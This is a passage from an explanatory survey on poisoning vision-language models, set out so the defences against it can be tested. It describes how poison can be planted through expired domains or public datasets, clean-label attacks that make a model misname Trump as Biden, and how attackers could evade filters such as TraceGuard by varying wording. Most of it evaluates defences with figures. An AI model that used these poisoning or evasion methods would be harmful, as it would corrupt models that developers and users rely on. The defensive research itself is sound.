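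Offering the developer a finished dataset would be more practical. Sun and colleagues point out that people often download tuning data from public sites such as Hugging Face without checking it. An attacker could publish several thousand useful examples there with fifty poisoned ones among them. The attacker could also work for a contractor that writes examples for AI companies. Souly and colleagues consider this possible, but note that researchers have studied it much less than poisoning the web. Whoever assembles a small dataset may read it, so the poison would have to be clean-label.

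Preference data is harder still to poison, because the attacker has to supply two answers with each picture. Jian and Yang assume a developer who accepts complete pairs from outsiders, but they built much of their own clean data differently. For the general descriptions, they took existing pictures, had the model write five answers about each, and used a second model to pick the best and the worst. An outsider who contributed only pictures to such a process couldn't make sure that one answer said "Biden" and the other "Trump". The yes-or-no questions came from a published dataset, and anyone able to tamper with a dataset like that could supply the answers too.

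### Signs of real use

Carlini and colleagues also checked whether anyone had already used the expired-domain method. They looked for domains that had changed owners and now served different pictures. In Conceptual Captions, they found one such domain, but its new owner was only showing advertisements. They checked a few thousand domains from LAION-400M, including the 700 with the most altered pictures, and found nothing malicious. They last downloaded pictures for this comparison in August 2022, and their check would miss attackers who posted pictures on sites they had always owned.

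The same researchers wrote that they knew of no real poisoning attack on a web-scale dataset. They thought this might be partly because earlier work had not explained how to get the poison in, which their own paper largely did. Criminals already buy expired domains to spread malware and take over e-mail accounts, so the skills are common. It is less obvious how someone would profit from making a model misname a politician, but people also vandalise Wikipedia without profiting from it.

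## Countermeasures that have been tested

A developer can filter the training data, change how the model trains, or repair and test the finished model. Researchers have tried all three approaches on CLIP, mostly against trigger backdoors. Very few defences deal with triggerless poison in models that answer in words. In 2024, Xu and colleagues tested two ways of altering the training pictures and left other defences to future work. Most of the later evidence comes from two papers published in autumn 2026. Jian and Yang tried several known defences against their own attack, and Li and colleagues built a filter called TraceGuard and tested it against Shadowcast and other attacks.

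### Comparing each picture with its caption

The simplest filter removes pairs whose caption doesn't fit the picture. Yang and colleagues used a separate, clean CLIP model to measure the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between each picture and its caption. In their sheep and aeroplane attack, the distance was mostly about 0.75 for clean pairs and about 0.85 for poison pairs, so they removed every pair above 0.80. A developer who doesn't know which pairs are poison could choose the threshold by checking a random sample by hand.

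When the model was trained on the filtered data, the first aeroplane in a search for sheep appeared at position 49 on average, compared with position 2 without the filter and 51 in a clean model. Ordinary searches still worked about as well as before.

This filter needs a CLIP model that is already trained and clean. In *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023) tried using the model still in training instead, after its first pass over the data. Although they chose the threshold knowing exactly which pairs were poisoned, the filter performed poorly. At a poison rate of 0.005%, removing three-quarters of the poison also removed 16% of the clean pairs, and the attack still worked on more than half of the photographs. At 0.1%, it removed 98% of the clean pairs.

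Public CLIP models now make the check easy, and Li and colleagues used one to compare several filters. The table shows the share of poisoned pairs that each filter removed, with the share of clean pairs it removed in brackets.

| Attack | Caption check with CLIP | Caption check with a vision-language model | Outlier detector | TraceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One photograph, false captions | 100% (4.8%) | 32% (31.0%) | 0% (0%) | 100% (4.8%) |
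| Class to class, false captions | 99.7% (4.7%) | 99.2% (10.1%) | 0.4% (1.4%) | 99.5% (4.7%) |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 93.7% (4.1%) | 93.8% (31.1%) | 0% (0%) | 91.3% (4.1%) |
| Shadowcast | 0% (5.2%) | 14% (23.4%) | 50% (5.0%) | 100% (7.4%) |
| MP-Nav, on a vision-language model | 0% (5.1%) | 0% (23.4%) | 10% (2.7%) | 100% (4.5%) |

The CLIP check caught nearly all the dirty-label poison but none of the Shadowcast poison. Shadowcast's detailed captions may well fit their pictures better than the average clean caption does. The check with a vision-language model did worse than chance on Shadowcast, discarding 23% of the clean pairs and only 14% of the poisoned ones.

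A developer might do better by having the model identify the people in the training pictures before tuning, then comparing its answers with the captions. In the two-number example, the clean model calls the altered photograph "Trump", so it might name Trump in dozens of pictures captioned "Biden", which would be easy to notice. None of these studies tried this check. It should work best when the attacker has used the same encoder as the model, and it may fail against gradient alignment, which doesn't rely on making the encoder represent one picture like another.

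### Looking for isolated pictures

Other filters look for pictures with unusual features, regardless of whether the caption is true. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) trained CLIP on the suspect data and found that poison samples lay far from everything else in the model's feature space. Training had moved them away from pictures of the same kind, and at a poison rate of 0.01%, a random batch of 1,024 pairs rarely contains a second poison sample that could be a close neighbour.

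One of their measures, the simplified local outlier factor (SLOF), is

SLOF(q) = (1/k) Σ d(q)/d(o),

where d is the distance from a picture to its k-th nearest neighbour, and the sum covers the k nearest neighbours o of picture q. Suppose that a picture's 16th neighbour is 0.9 away, while each of its neighbours has its own 16th neighbour at 0.3. The score is then 3, whereas a picture in an evenly filled region scores about 1. A simpler measure uses d(q) alone. A third, called DAO, raises each ratio to a power that depends on how many dimensions the data fills locally.

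In the single-photograph attack, SLOF ranked a random poison sample above a random clean one 99.96% of the time with one type of image encoder and 98.5% with another. For a trigger backdoor with true captions, the figures were 97% and 71%. When Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and retrained the model, most of the trigger backdoors they tested succeeded less than 1% of the time.

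Removing a tenth of the data barely affected the model's accuracy, partly because web datasets contain many useless examples. Some of the removed pictures were placeholders with the text "this image is no longer available", still paired with the original captions. The scoring took 15 minutes on four large graphics cards, not counting the time to train the model that supplies the features.

Jian and Yang tried the same three measures on their altered pictures of cars and traffic lights, using features from public CLIP encoders. Deleting 10% of the pictures at random would remove about 10% of the poison. Deleting the 10% that the simple distance ranked as most isolated removed 0.3% of the poison, and doing the same with DAO removed under 1%. SLOF's top 10% contained 8.5% of the poison with a smaller encoder and 12.9% with a larger one.

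Results so far below chance mean that the simple distance and DAO rated the altered pictures as more ordinary than most clean ones. This makes some sense, because a batch of poison about blue cars contains many similar pictures, which are close neighbours of one another. Jian and Yang also skipped a step that Huang and colleagues had included, training an encoder on the poisoned data, so training couldn't move the poison away from the other pictures. Jian and Yang did not run the filters on the Trump–Biden poison.

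In the comparison by Li and colleagues, a detector of this kind caught half of Shadowcast's poisoned samples. That is better, but an attacker who can add twice as many could make up for the loss. In the single-photograph attack, the same detector removed no samples, clean or poisoned, although Huang and colleagues had found almost perfect rankings for that attack. The choice of threshold or batch may explain the difference.

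### Comparing two sets of neighbours

TraceGuard removed all of Shadowcast's poison in that comparison. It looks for examples whose pictures and texts belong to different neighbourhoods. For each example i, it finds the 10 pictures most similar to its own and computes

S(i) = (1/10) Σ cos(text i, text j),

where j runs over those 10 neighbours. The score is low if similar pictures have quite different texts. TraceGuard also does this in the other direction, starting from the texts.

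Two of its other measures examine the wording of the texts. One finds the phrase in each text that recurs most often across the dataset. The other deletes a phrase and checks whether the remaining text fits the neighbours' texts better. If the neighbours of an altered photograph of Biden are ordinary pictures of men at podiums, deleting "Joe Biden" from its caption should make the caption more similar to theirs.

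The filter ranks all examples by several combinations of these measures and flags those near the top of more than one ranking. It then looks for a phrase that is common among the flagged examples and rare elsewhere, and can flag every other example that contains it. Li and colleagues did not need an estimate of the poison rate and did not train a model on the suspect data.

This last step is well suited to detecting Shadowcast, because the attack depends on a name that recurs in dozens of captions. But TraceGuard may be detecting an unusual topic rather than poison. A dataset with several hundred genuine photographs of Biden would be a harder test, because deleting every example with his name in the caption would remove those too. TraceGuard also removed 5–10% of the examples from datasets with no poison, and 20% when the data came from several sources.

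Removing most of the poison doesn't guarantee a safe model. TraceGuard caught 91% of the poison from *ToxicTextCLIP*, yet the attack succeeded 94.0% of the time after filtering, compared with 93.1% before. In a separate control, deleting only the detected poison left a success rate of 79%, while deleting all of it reduced the rate to 1.6%, so the few samples that detection missed were enough to keep the attack working. With one of the trigger backdoors, TraceGuard missed the poison at all four poison rates below 5% that Li and colleagues tested, but caught it at higher rates.

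An attacker who knew about TraceGuard could try to evade it by varying the wording. For one attack with a trigger phrase, using two alternative phrasings cut the share of poison TraceGuard removed from 100% to 13%. Varying the wording did not help *MP-Nav*. Nobody has yet reported testing TraceGuard on DPOison-VL, which appeared a month later.

### Giving pictures other captions during training

A developer can also break up pairs instead of deleting them. RoCLIP, a method by Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, relies on a difference in early training: the model learns to match correct pairs quickly because thousands of similar pairs reinforce the match, while false pairs lack that reinforcement. On every third pass over the data, RoCLIP therefore replaces each picture's caption with the best match from a changing pool of random captions, 2% as large as the dataset. A picture of a dog usually gets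 another caption about a dog, while a picture of a deer that the attacker has captioned as a truck gets either a random caption or one about deer.

RoCLIP also crops, flips and recolours the pictures and swaps words in the captions. The researchers trained CLIP on a million image-caption pairs and attacked 16 photographs with 50 false captions each. The model assigned the attacker's class to 15 of the photographs (93.75%) without RoCLIP and to 2 (12.5%) with it. In a smaller test, the image and text changes alone cut the attack's success rate from 75% to 12.5%, and the caption pool alone cut it to zero.

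The matching makes mistakes with clean pictures too, which lowers accuracy somewhat. On ImageNet, zero-shot accuracy fell from 9.6% to 6.6%. Matching on every second pass stopped the attack completely at poison rates up to 0.5%, but accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, fell from 34.9% to 21.3%. When Li and colleagues tried RoCLIP on the class-to-class attack, it reduced the attack's score by 21 points, about as much as TraceGuard did, but it lowered performance on clean data by 59 points, compared with half a point for TraceGuard.

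*Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* blames such mistakes on RoCLIP's use of a single list of features for the whole picture. Its own method, OTCCLIP, compares small patches of the picture with individual words. It computes

minimise Σ T(u,v) C(u,v) over T,

where C(u,v) is low if patch u resembles word v, and T(u,v) is how much of patch u the method assigns to word v. Every patch and every word must be used up. For a dog on grass with the caption "a basketball on grass", the grass is cheap to assign, but the patches showing the dog have no suitable word, which raises the total. OTCCLIP also adjusts the training formula to use these detailed matches. It reduced the success of single-photograph attacks and trigger backdoors to 0% in most tests.

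Both methods protect CLIP's training and depend on a mismatch between picture and caption. They are hard to apply to instruction tuning, where an answer belongs to a particular question, or to clean-label poison, where the caption is already right. RobustIT, a 2025 method that adds a constraint to instruction tuning itself, is one of the few alternatives. Li and colleagues found that it cut *MP-Nav*'s success rate from 94% to zero but lowered performance on clean data by 37 points. TraceGuard cut the success rate to under 1% and lowered clean-data performance by 14 points.

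### Cropping and compressing the pictures

Clean-label poison depends on thousands of small pixel changes, so altering the pictures before or during training might destroy it. Random cropping shifts and resizes the pattern, and JPEG compression removes fine detail that people hardly notice.

Xu and colleagues tested two defenses against the Shadowcast attack, applying each to all the training pictures for LLaVA-1.5. The attack still worked on all four of its tasks with random resizing and cropping, and on three of the four with JPEG compression. Attackers who anticipate either transformation can regain some success by including it in their search for pixel changes.

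Jian and Yang transformed only the poison pictures and varied the poison rate from 1% to 8%. With random resizing or cropping, the model still called Trump "Biden" in about 90% of photographs at a poison rate of 3%. The traffic-light attack did about as well at 4%. With JPEG compression, the Trump–Biden attack remained strong at moderate rates, the traffic-light attack needed more poison, and the car attack had little success even at the highest rates. Jian and Yang suggest that the pixel changes for cars were more fragile, but don't explain why.

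Developers lose little by using these transformations, which take little compute and didn't noticeably reduce accuracy on pictures of the destination concept. But the only attack that compression mostly blocked involved the colour of cars, and developers can't know in advance which kind of attack to expect.

### Repairing a poisoned model

A developer who suspects poison can continue training the model on clean data. Yang and colleagues tried this on their poisoned CLIP model, using captioned pictures from Visual Genome. Before the repair, 94% of searches for sheep had an aeroplane in the first ten results. After 50 batches of 128 pairs, 3% did. With a learning rate a hundred times higher, 47% of searches were still affected after five passes through the clean data.

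*CleanCLIP* describes a repair for trigger backdoors, with which ordinary training on clean pairs hardly helped. In one test, a patch on the picture fooled the poisoned model 99.9% of the time, and 99.8% after further training on 100,000 clean pairs. CleanCLIP adds a second term to the formula:

L = λ₁L_CLIP + λ₂L_SS.

λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the two losses. L_CLIP is CLIP's usual loss. L_SS pulls each picture towards an altered copy of itself and each caption towards a reworded copy, without comparing pictures with text. This makes the model organise pictures by what they show, which weakens the link between the patch and the attacker's word. With both losses, the patch's success rate fell to 10.5% and zero-shot accuracy fell from 19.1% to 18.1%. L_SS alone reduced the success rate to 0.9% but lowered accuracy to 13.1%.

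Ordinary training probably repaired the sheep and aeroplane error because Visual Genome contains correctly captioned aeroplanes, which contradict the poison. It contains nothing that contradicts a patch, so in this case the triggerless attack is easier to undo. Repairing a model that calls Trump "Biden" would presumably require correctly named photographs of Trump, which a developer who doesn't know about the error has no particular reason to include. None of these studies tried such a repair on a model poisoned with Shadowcast or DPOison-VL.

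CleanCLIP's experiments cover only attacks that use triggers. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman later used its formula to train CLIP from scratch on poisoned data, a use its inventors did not intend. Used this way, the formula reduced the success rate of the single-photograph attack from 75% to 25% but had no effect on a patch backdoor.

Other repairs start by reconstructing the trigger. A program searches for a small pattern that makes the model give the same answer for almost any picture, and the developer then trains the model to ignore that pattern. Huang and colleagues used such a search to study an accidental backdoor. The Conceptual Captions dataset contains 798 similar pictures of birthday cakes with an identical caption. The researchers recovered a pattern from a public model trained on a larger dataset of the same kind. Adding this pattern to unrelated pictures made the model choose the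 cake caption for 99% of them.

Defenses that search a model for a hidden trigger pattern have nothing to find in one that confuses Trump with Biden, because the only "trigger" is Trump's face, which is supposed to affect the answer. Filters that inspect users' pictures for hidden marks have the same problem.

### Testing names before release

The most direct defence is to show the finished model photographs of known people and things and check its answers. If an attack works on a share p of photographs, the chance that n independent test photographs all fail to reveal it is (1 − p)ⁿ. At Shadowcast's 95% success rate, two photographs of Trump would both fail to reveal the error in only one test in 400. At the 16% success rate of the weaker attack that Jian and Yang transferred to Qwen3-VL-8B, ten photographs would all fail to reveal it 17% of the time, and twenty about 3% of the time.

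Testing a model on 10,000 people, with twenty photographs of each, would take only 200,000 questions. But the attacker chooses the target, which may not be on the tester's list. Testing only heads of state would catch the Trump–Biden swap but not an attack on a regional politician, a brand of medicine or a warning light on one make of car. It would also miss a single-photograph attack unless the test included that photograph. Models that refuse to name people need a different test.

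The training data can narrow the search a little, since Shadowcast's captions have to name Biden. A developer could list the names that recur in the tuning data, show the model a large and varied collection of faces before and after tuning, and look for any name that has become much more common in its answers. The developer would not need to guess the original concept, as long as the collection included some pictures of it. None of the studies here measured how well this or any other pre-release test works.
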